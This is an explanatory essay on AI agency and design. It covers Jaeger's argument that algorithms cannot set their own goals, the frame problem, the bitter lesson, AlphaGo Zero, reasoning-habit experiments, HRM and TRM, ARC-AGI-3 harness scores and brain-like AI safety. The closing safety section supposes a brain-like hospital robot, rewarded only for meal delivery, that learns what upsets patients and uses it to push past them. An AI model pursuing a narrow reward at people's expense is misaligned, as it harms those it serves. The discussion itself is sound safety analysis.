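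The contrast between large and small worlds is also too sharp. Jaeger writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. This is true of a chess program, but a program that drives a car can't see a child behind a parked van. He might reply that the program's world consists only of its camera signals, but by the same standard, a human driver's world would consist only of the signals from her senses. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a program can find out what is relevant and whether it can have goals of its own.

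### The frame problem

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated how hard it is to find what is relevant. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

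Its designers build another robot that works out all the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers tell their next robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It does nothing, because it is busy establishing that thousands of consequences are irrelevant, and the bomb explodes again.

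John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a narrower frame problem in 1969. A robot that reasons by logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, its programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 of them, such as "moving the wagon does not change the colour of the walls". Logicians have largely solved this version with a general rule that facts stay the same unless something is known to change them. The rule does not determine which of the remaining consequences are worth considering.

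### Relevance realisation

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the term relevance realisation for the capacity to pick out what matters in a situation without examining everything. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument that no algorithm can have this capacity. It argues that a program can search for relevant facts only within some limited set, and that choosing the set is itself a question of relevance. The program would therefore need a second search to choose the set, a third to set up the second, and so on without end.

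They add that relevant things share no property that a programmer could write into a definition. They compare relevance with fitness in evolution. Thick fur makes an animal fitter in the Arctic but not in a desert, and no trait makes an animal fit everywhere. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem either, because a rule such as "do what worked last time" helps only an agent that can already tell which past situation resembles the present one in relevant ways.

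But the regress stops as soon as something narrows the search without a search of its own. A bacterium's receptors do this, and Jaeger himself describes bacteria as coping with the problem through evolved mechanisms. Training can do something similar for a neural network. A network that has learned to recognise cats responds strongly to ears and whiskers and only weakly to the wallpaper behind them, without first examining the wallpaper and deciding to ignore it. The regress shows that no system, including an organism, can work out what is relevant entirely from scratch.

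The comparison with fitness also counts against the conclusion. Although fit animals have no single trait in common, variation and selection can produce them, and a computer can carry out both processes.

Vervaeke himself explains relevance realisation as opponent processing, in which an agent pursues opposing strategies and shifts resources between them. Someone picking berries might spend most of her time at a bush she knows and the rest looking for others, then search more widely as the first bush runs out. Programmers have long built this trade-off between exploiting and exploring into reinforcement learning. Jaeger and colleagues accept that Vervaeke's explanation, as it stands, is compatible with computation. They object that it takes the agent's goals for granted, so their argument again depends on where goals come from.

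### Uses that nobody can list

A separate argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer it. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, observe that a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can deduce one use from another, because a paperweight only has to be heavy and a nutcracker needs a hard corner. New uses also appear as people's goals and abilities change, so nobody can list them all in advance.

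Roli and colleagues argue that organisms can discover new uses for objects, as crows and chimpanzees do when they improvise tools, but that no algorithm can. In their view, an algorithm can work only with the objects and properties that its designers defined, or with whatever follows from them.

They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block as a tool. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and learn that it is hard and sharp. But it would not know that hardness and sharpness are relevant to opening the coconut and that the block's ability to slide to the left is irrelevant. If the solution takes several steps, the robot cannot tell that it is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck.

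The fact that nobody could list every use of an engine block does not mean there is a use no program could find. Nobody can list all the whole numbers either, since there is always a larger one, yet a program that counts upwards will eventually reach any number you choose.

Jaeger and colleagues support their view with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but this argument has the same gap. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But a mathematician can add any of these statements as a new axiom, and the theorems do not show that people can recognise every truth that a program misses.

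A robot can also use an object in a way that its program doesn't list. The program may just turn camera images into motor commands, and any use the robot can make of the block is some sequence of those commands. Roli and colleagues considered the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody listed, and answered that people still choose the variables and the measure of success. But people can choose pixels as the input without listing everything that a picture might show.

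They are right that blind search is hopeless for hard problems. Suppose the robot can do 200 different things at each step, and opening the coconut takes three particular actions in a row. There are 200³, or 8 million, possible sequences. At ten seconds each, trying them all would take about two and a half years. But a robot that has already handled many objects may have learned that hard corners break brittle shells. If that knowledge leaves 20 promising actions at each step, trying all 8,000 sequences takes about 22 hours.

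Roli and colleagues have better evidence from simulations of evolution. In one called Avida, small programs copy themselves, compete, and sometimes evolve to live off one another. But they can feed only on what the researchers defined as food at the start, and simulations of this kind tend to stop producing greater complexity after a while.

Algorithms that control physical equipment are less confined. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an evolutionary algorithm that rewired a real electronic circuit. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Some of the resulting circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had listed this use, and nothing in the algorithm represented radio.

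The radio is good evidence that a program can find a use for its equipment that its designers never thought of, though it is no evidence that a program can choose its own goal, because the researchers set the goal. Roli and colleagues could say that the use was implicit in the equipment, but if "implicit" covers everything that a system's parts can physically do, a crow's tool use is also implicit in its beak and brain.

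### The reply from computation

The artificial life researchers Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands argue in *Strange (mental) machines* that an algorithm can describe anything an organism reliably does. They reason that intelligent behaviour has to be consistent, because an animal that responded arbitrarily to danger would not survive long. Consistent behaviour needs a mechanism, and an algorithm is a step-by-step description of a mechanism. They don't mean that animals run programs. A Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, does not calculate anything, but an engineer could write a program that does the same job.

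They also ask how an organism judges what is good or bad for it. If it judges through physical changes in its structure, an algorithm can describe those changes. If it needs something more, the defenders of living meaning have to explain what that is and where it comes from.

Consistency does not guarantee that an algorithm exists. Whether a given program will ever stop, one of the questions that defeat AIXI, has a definite answer in each case, but no algorithm can find that answer for every program. The reply therefore also needs the assumption that no process in an organism has definite outcomes that no algorithm can compute. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues leave this open, and note that nobody has shown that undecidability exists in the physical world.

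Watching organisms is unlikely to settle the question. An organism makes a finite number of responses in its life, and some program can reproduce any finite record of situations and responses, if only by looking up each response in a table. Nobody could write that table in advance, but because such a program always exists, no record of behaviour could prove that an organism had done something uncomputable.

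In *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026), Rubin, Roli and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the claim that organisms are not computable. It can mean that no algorithm could generate an organism's behaviour, that no finite set of axioms could capture everything about the organism, or that computation doesn't explain the organism's agency even when a program predicts what it will do. Only the first would mean that organisms can do things that no program can.

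Their claim is closest to the failure of explanation. They accept that programs can simulate some aspects of living things, but deny that an algorithm can fully describe how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence. In 2022 Roli, with Jaeger and Kauffman, had made the bolder claim that no algorithm could perform all the possible behaviours of an organism.

The mathematical case for the bolder claim comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computable model of an organism can be complete. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed Rosen's scheme as a computable set of equations. Rubin and colleagues object that the equations misrepresent the scheme, and suggest that Rosen is right if "computable" refers only to processes that end. That would not support Jaeger's argument, because his definition of an algorithm includes procedures that run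 forever, as a web server is meant to.

Even a perfect simulation might lack something the original has. The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, and a simulated chess player can win real games. Solving a problem is more like chess than rain, because the result is information, which a simulation can deliver. Digestion is more like rain. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling hungry is more like chess or rain.

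An online review of the paper by Jaeger and colleagues, also headed *Naturalizing relevance realization*, raises the different objection that they considered only classical computation, so a less conventional form of information processing might still solve the problem of relevance.

### Do goals require a living body?

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, questions whether an autonomous agent has to be alive. She uses three conditions from the enactive literature, none of which mentions life. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from within the person's body, but it is not the person's action because it serves none of their goals.

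Tomczyk argues that a person and a device can form a single agent if each continually affects the other, as when a blind person navigates with a device that turns images into sounds. This agent as a whole is not alive, but Tomczyk accepts that the person supplies the goals, so the example shows only that an agent can have lifeless parts. She leaves entirely artificial agents for separate treatment, though she expects that an autonomous one, if built, would function like an organism without being alive.

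Even if people set a machine's goals, those goals need not determine what it can do. Jaeger describes a language model as a program for one task, completing phrases. This fairly describes what the first stage of training rewards, but we can infer little from it about the abilities that result. Being able to translate helps a model predict a French text that follows its English original, so training can produce a translator even though nobody made translation the goal. Models trained on the same objective can also differ greatly in ability because of their size and data.

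A program can also form intermediate goals. If a user asks an agent for the cheapest way to get to Lisbon, the agent might decide to look up flights from another city, which the user never suggested. The user did supply the final goal, but people don't choose all their final goals either, since nobody decides to feel hungry. Jaeger would answer that eating keeps the person alive, while a cheap ticket does nothing for the agent. This is a real difference, but it concerns who benefits from the goal, not how well the agent pursues it.

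### Jaeger's list in 2026

Jaeger wrote that algorithms can't compete with people in situations that call for common sense, involve ill-defined problems or misleading information, or require a new frame of reference. He also predicted that they would never surpass people in general intelligence.

Some current agents are less confined than the programs Jaeger described. In August 2026, Rubin and colleagues described agents that adapt within a conversation, use tools and respond to the results, and carry information from one session to the next. These abilities do not show how well agents handle problems that nobody has defined for them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover, tests this more directly. A program that often worked out what counts as winning would be evidence against the claim that programs need someone to define every problem.

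Success in these games would be limited evidence, because the designers of each game chose the possible actions and the way to win. It would not show that an agent could run a hospital during a flood.

Changing one's frame of reference is harder to test. Roli and colleagues describe a puzzle that looks like arithmetic, but the answer is the number of closed loops in the digits. The answer for 8096 is 5, because the 8 has two loops and each of the other digits has one. Versions of this puzzle have circulated online for years, so a language model that solves it may only have memorized the answer. A fair test would need puzzles that require a change of view nobody has published.

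No test score would refute the claim that nothing matters to a machine. Rubin and colleagues point out that agents still depend on people for their objectives, training, computers and electricity. An agent may revise its plans thousands of times without rebuilding anything it needs to run. Jaeger thinks a program's symbols have meaning only for the people who use it, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the program understood it.

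The phrase "sets its own goals" in Jaeger's argument combines these two kinds of claim. If the phrase means forming aims that nobody specified, some programs already do this to a degree, so the premise that only a self-making system can set its own goals is false. If it means having goals that arise from making oneself, the premise is true by definition, but Jaeger then needs a separate reason to think that a system without such goals must fail at some task. The arguments from relevance and unlistable uses do not provide one.

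Roli and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated program from a true agent by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their theory also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves. This is a good reason to take the theory seriously in biology, but not to expect that a program will fail.

A better test would compare a machine that makes and repairs itself with an ordinary program on problems new to both. Rubin and colleagues see early steps towards such machines in synthetic cells and networks of chemical reactions. If Jaeger is right, the self-making machine should eventually solve problems that the program can't, but nobody has yet built one capable enough for this test.

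## Does starting from human cognition produce more capable machines?

Researchers have compared programs that start from human knowledge, habits or brain structure with programs that don't. These comparisons cover games, puzzles and language models rather than whole minds. In most of them, the programs also differ in other ways, so a higher score may not be due to the human starting point.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

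The best-known argument against building on human thought is Richard Sutton's claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997, a program that searched very deeply beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go and computer vision.

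Sutton attributes the success of general methods over built-in knowledge to the falling price of computation, which most researchers treat as fixed. Suppose expert knowledge helps a chess program as much as 100 times more computing power would. If the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, a program without the knowledge will reach that level in about 13 years. But the expert program runs on faster computers too, so it will keep its lead unless its knowledge stops it from using the extra power well. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

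Sutton's evidence is a series of historical cases, not controlled experiments. The 1997 chess program had special hardware as well as a simpler method. The winning methods also kept some human design. Image-recognition networks, for example, use convolution, which applies the same filter to every part of a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. He names convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that lasted, but he gives no way to tell in advance which ideas will last.

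Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021). They argue that the mind has many different parts and that no single principle will reproduce it. They point out that victory in Go took a combination of deep learning, reinforcement learning and two kinds of search. They also compare two self-driving systems. Nvidia's 2016 system, a single network that turned camera images into steering commands, usually needed a human to take over after a few hours, while Waymo's more modular system could go thousands of hours. But the two projects differed in much more than modularity, so the comparison is weak evidence that modules made the difference.

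Sutton opposes building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and other agents. His argument applies to writing Lake and colleagues' start-up software by hand, and to Marcus and Davis's proposal to begin with knowledge of time, space, causality, objects and people. It doesn't apply to learning from action, which Sutton has promoted throughout his career and which he and Rafiee connect with the enactive approach. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", and Turing's child machine had much the same purpose.

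### Go without human games

The Go program AlphaGo Zero came closer to a controlled test. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

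Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses these to explore promising lines of play. The share of the search that goes to each move gives an improved set of probabilities, π. After the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

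where the sum covers every possible move a. (The full formula has another term that keeps the weights small.) The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's figure. A better network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

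After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It also had a newer network design, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of human games. The team therefore trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day. The two networks shared a design, but self-play kept supplying new and better games while the collection of human games stayed the same.

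AlphaGo Master offers a fairer comparison because it started from human games and then improved through self-play, using the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-written board features, so the result doesn't separate their effect from that of the human games.

In Go, copying human games was convenient, as Turing expected, because it saved time at the beginning, but it was neither necessary for reaching the highest level nor the best route to strong play. Go is unusually favourable to learning without human examples, though, because the programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, so a computer could simulate every game exactly and determine the winner. A robot that made one attempt a minute at a physical task would need more than nine years for 4.9 million attempts.

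### Are language models a bootstrap from human thought?

Developers first train language models on human text, then improve them with reinforcement learning. This looks like bootstrapping, in which a system uses borrowed abilities to build greater ones.

Starting from human data helps much more with language than with Go. A Go player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, and one side wins every game, so even random play gives the program something to learn from. An untrained language model might choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of 100,000. Its chance of writing one particular nine-token answer would be 1 in 10^45, so it would almost never earn a reward. Training on human text first makes good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find them.

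Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes roughly this view. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he described training on text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives animals much of their starting ability. He said this training gives a model knowledge and more general problem-solving skills. He suspected that models rely too much on the memorised knowledge, and would like to remove much of it and keep the skills. He compared such models to ghosts rather than animals, because they come from imitating what people have written.

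Sutton had told Patel a month earlier that he did not consider language models a good place to start. In his view, they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and they have no goal that would make one response right and another wrong. Without such a standard, he argued, a model can't learn from its experience. He was unsure whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computation. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

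*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, accepts that training on human data has produced systems with a wide range of abilities, but argues that imitation alone can't take them far beyond what people already know. Dupoux and colleagues cite this among their reasons for looking beyond text-based models. Silver and Sutton also warn that a system trained on human reasoning may inherit human errors. A system trained on the reasoning of people who lived 5,000 years ago, for example, might explain physical events as the work of spirits.

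One of their own examples, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, fits the bootstrapping account well. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with a program that checked whether each proof was valid. The human proofs made it possible to start, and the checker provided the standard of success that Sutton finds missing from language models.

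Sutton's objection therefore applies mainly to models that only imitate, and to fields where computers can't check the answers. It is harder to know whether starting from human data eventually holds a system back, as human games seem to have done in Go. Testing this would require an equally capable system that had never learned from human text, which no one has.

### Four habits that helped a model improve

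*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows more precisely what a model can gain from human thinking. The experiment tested two small language models on the game of Countdown, in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion weights. The researchers trained both with the same reinforcement learning, using 250 rounds and four attempts at each problem. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 rounds, Qwen began writing much longer and more accurate answers, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only 30%.

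Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits of skilled human problem solvers:

- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

In the example above, a player might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and then look for a way to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. This combines backward chaining with a subgoal.

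Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked. These observations could not establish that the habits caused the improvement, because the two companies had trained their models differently in many other ways.

The researchers therefore changed the habits directly. They had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write sample solutions that showed chosen combinations of the habits. They then trained Llama briefly on these examples, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

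The longer answers do not seem to have helped simply by giving the model more room to compute. When the researchers primed Llama with answers that contained no reasoning, or meaningless filler as long as the real examples, it still reached only about 30 to 35%. Priming Qwen with empty reasoning made it stop exploring the four habits.

They also primed Llama with examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as the model that had seen correct solutions. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the game, so Llama only needed to start with habits that sometimes led to them.

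Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems when it checks its work and 10% when it doesn't, and that each round of training makes it behave like its successful attempts. The odds that it checks its work then triple every round. If it at first checks its work 20% of the time, it will check 87% of the time after three rounds. If it starts at 0.1%, it will reach only 2.6%, and if it never checks, this training can't teach it to.

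Priming with Countdown solutions might have taught Llama something useful only for Countdown, so the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical text from the web. They found that even this text seldom contains backtracking or verification. They made one set of documents rich in the four habits and another with very little of them, each containing 8.3 million word fragments. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format. After further training on the first set, Llama matched Qwen at Countdown, while the second set helped little. This is their best-controlled comparison, because the starting model, amount of text, format and later training were all the same.

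The habits were not equally useful in this game. When the researchers primed Llama with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining did survive when the examples paired either one only with backtracking. Training also changed the human form of verification in Qwen. Early on, the model would write that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high, but later it just tried one solution after another until it found the right one.

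The results strongly support starting from human habits of reasoning when a small language model has to learn Countdown, but they don't show that such a model is a good way to play the game. Four numbers can be combined in at most 7,680 ways using each once (24 orders, 5 arrangements of brackets and 64 choices of operations), and a simple program can try them all almost instantly. Backtracking and checking are also standard parts of computer search, so a designer could have included them without studying people. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits, and suggest that future systems may discover ways of reasoning that people don't use.

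### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A brain-inspired system can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the brain. In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. Its designers modelled it on how the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. A slow module makes a general plan while a fast module works out the details.

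Sapient tested HRM on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each ARC puzzle gives a few example input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. HRM scored 41% on the public puzzles, higher than several far larger language models of the time.

HRM works in up to 16 rounds. In each round, the fast module runs twice and then the slow module runs once, and this cycle happens twice before the system produces an answer. If the system continues, it passes its internal state to the next round to improve the answer. During training, an algorithm compares each round's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights.

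ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, tested which of HRM's components mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first reports that HRM solved 32% of a set of puzzles that were not available online, which ARC Prize considered impressive for a model of its size. HRM solved 2% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer had the same number of weights and scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

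The repeated rounds made much more difference. Allowing a second round during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. With only one round to answer, a model trained with up to 16 rounds still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. So the extra rounds improved what the network learned, as well as giving it more time to correct an answer. ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, used a similar loop.

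The experiments also showed that HRM, unlike a person, can't attempt a new puzzle from its examples alone. It identifies each puzzle by a code instead of using the examples when it answers, and that code must have appeared in its training. The training data included the example grids, though not the test answers, for the puzzles on which HRM was later scored. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

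Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and removed most of the brain-inspired structure. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses a single network with two layers. It keeps two internal records, which she describes simply as the current answer and the reasoning that led to it. The network updates its reasoning six times, revises the answer, and repeats the process. These are the percentages of test puzzles that the systems solved, using the best version of TRM for each test:

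| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass (27 million weights) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM (27 million weights) | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM (5 to 7 million weights) | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |

The table makes TRM look more versatile than it is, because the version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. TRM differs from HRM in several ways, so Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on Sudoku, where TRM scored 87.4%. Using separate networks for the two jobs, as HRM does, lowered the score to 82.4%. Doubling the layers and halving the updates instead lowered it to 79.5%.

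The largest drop came from restoring a shortcut that HRM used in training. HRM's training algorithm traces an error back through only the last two of the six steps in a round, on the assumption that the network's internal state has settled by then. TRM's algorithm traces it back through a whole cycle of reasoning and revision. With the shortcut restored, TRM scored 56.5%, almost the same as HRM. Most of its advantage in Sudoku therefore seems to depend on better training.

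Jolicoeur-Martineau's results gave some support to having two records, since a version with one scored 71.9% and a version with seven scored 77.6%. But Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to manage with one. Each channel of their single record, s, mixes its previous value with the network's latest output, o:

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × o

The rate a ranges from 1 in the fastest channel, which keeps only the latest output, to 1/49 in the slowest, where an output still has 54% of its original weight 30 steps later. The network reads all the channels, but the final answer comes only from the slower half.

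This design scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on Sudoku, 8.4 points higher on another collection of puzzles, and the same on mazes. Glass and colleagues used the same training data, number of weights and amount of computation for both designs, though they tuned some training settings separately. Their comparison on the ARC puzzles is less controlled because it uses TRM's published scores.

They suggest that reading the answer from slow channels keeps the network from memorising its training puzzles. In their tests, a plain version with one record solved more than 99% of the training puzzles but at most 57.4% of new Sudokus. If so, HRM's designers were right to give their system fast and slow parts, although this helped for a reason unrelated to planning. Other researchers disagree about whether the hierarchy is needed. Glass and colleagues list several studies in which it proved unnecessary,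 and a language-modelling study in which a two-speed design did better than a flat one.

The tiny systems also gain strength from voting, and this gain is easy to mistake for the result of good architecture. Both HRM and TRM solve many altered copies of each ARC puzzle, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and take a majority vote. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of TRM's performance comes from such methods rather than from its design. HRM drew useful ideas from the brain, but its high scores were poor evidence for the theory that inspired it.

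### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of memory

The strongest current systems are far larger and start from human text. ARC Prize tests them on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives two sets of scores for the model on the same hidden games. Each set was obtained with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

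ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long record to make room for more. ARC Prize ran Astra with different settings for how much it reasons before acting:

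| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. Within each row, the model, games and reasoning setting are the same, so the gap comes from the harness. TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large increase.

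OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests with Astra support the same conclusion.

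The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That complaint doesn't fit the Provider Adapter very well as described, since the adapter changes what the model can remember and doesn't include hints about how to play.

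ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before it released them. With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI. Astra also had to infer the goal of each game, so its success counts against Jaeger's view that a program needs someone to define its problems. But ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

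The benefit of memory somewhat supports CoALA's plan to add memory to a language model. But the Provider Adapter keeps its record in a form designed for the model, and nothing suggests that it reproduces how people remember and forget.

Astra's notes are relevant to the dispute between Sutton and Marcus. Astra described the games in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what rules they followed and which actions it planned to take. Marcus and Davis had argued that a capable machine needs explicit knowledge of individual objects and abstract rules, and that deep learning was poorly suited to providing it. The notes support the first claim but not the second, because training produced these representations without anyone designing them for the games. Sutton could claim this as a success for learning, though Astra had also been trained on a vast amount of human mathematics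 and program code.

Newer results continue the trend. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider's harness. In ARC Prize's separate competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, the best scores were 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, the latter up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and methods that let a program adapt during a test. The competition entries and OpenAI's models ran under different conditions, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

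These games also favor human-like minds. ARC Prize builds them only from what it calls core knowledge, the basic understanding of things such as objects that people acquire early in life. A machine that divides the world into very different categories might do badly on these games but be capable at other tasks. Astra scored highly after learning from human text, but there is no version trained without that text for comparison, so it is unclear how much the result depends on it.

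## Would a machine built on the human pattern be safer?

Some researchers favour the human pattern because they think it would be safer, even if another design would be more capable or quicker to build. People have spent thousands of years learning to predict, teach and restrain one another, and some of that experience might carry over to a machine that thinks like them. Critics expect such a machine to inherit human faults, or to lack the parts of human nature that keep those faults in check. Nobody has built a generally capable machine of this kind, so most of the evidence is indirect.

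### Familiar drives and missing ones

David Jilk and colleagues (2017) advocated neuromorphic machines, which use the brain's architecture without copying any particular person. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they argue that designers could use our extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. For example, parents know that a child who gets attention only by misbehaving will misbehave more, so they would know what to watch for in a machine that wanted attention. Nobody has comparable experience with a machine designed from scratch. The review also cites Eth (2017), who thinks that whole brain emulation is probably the safest route, especially if the person copied is unusually moral.

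An exact copy of a person's brain deserves about as much trust as that person, even if nobody understands how the brain produces good behaviour. A neuromorphic machine, which uses only some of the brain's design, has no original whose behaviour could justify trusting it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that research on brain emulation would produce neuromorphic machines first, because engineers can use part of what they learn about the brain long before they can copy all of it. Such machines might lack some of the safeguards in a complete brain.

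Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that a machine built on the human pattern could easily lack the social drives that help make people safe, such as sympathy and the wish for approval. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he traces these drives to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what a person finds rewarding. He distinguishes these circuits from the parts of the brain that learn from experience, mainly the cortex. A company that wants a clever machine has good reason to copy the learning parts, but it could replace the innate circuits with any reward it liked. A hospital robot built this way and rewarded only for delivering meals might learn exactly what upsets patients and use this knowledge only to get past them faster.

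Some people with psychopathy understand others well but feel little concern for them, which is some evidence for Byrnes's view. Jilk and colleagues respond to the worry about missing safeguards by saying that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any type of generally intelligent machine. That is a fair point against rival designs, but it doesn't make a partial copy safe. Since 2017 the most capable systems have been language models rather than neuromorphic machines, so nobody has been able to test whether knowledge of human drives would help as much as Jilk's group hoped.

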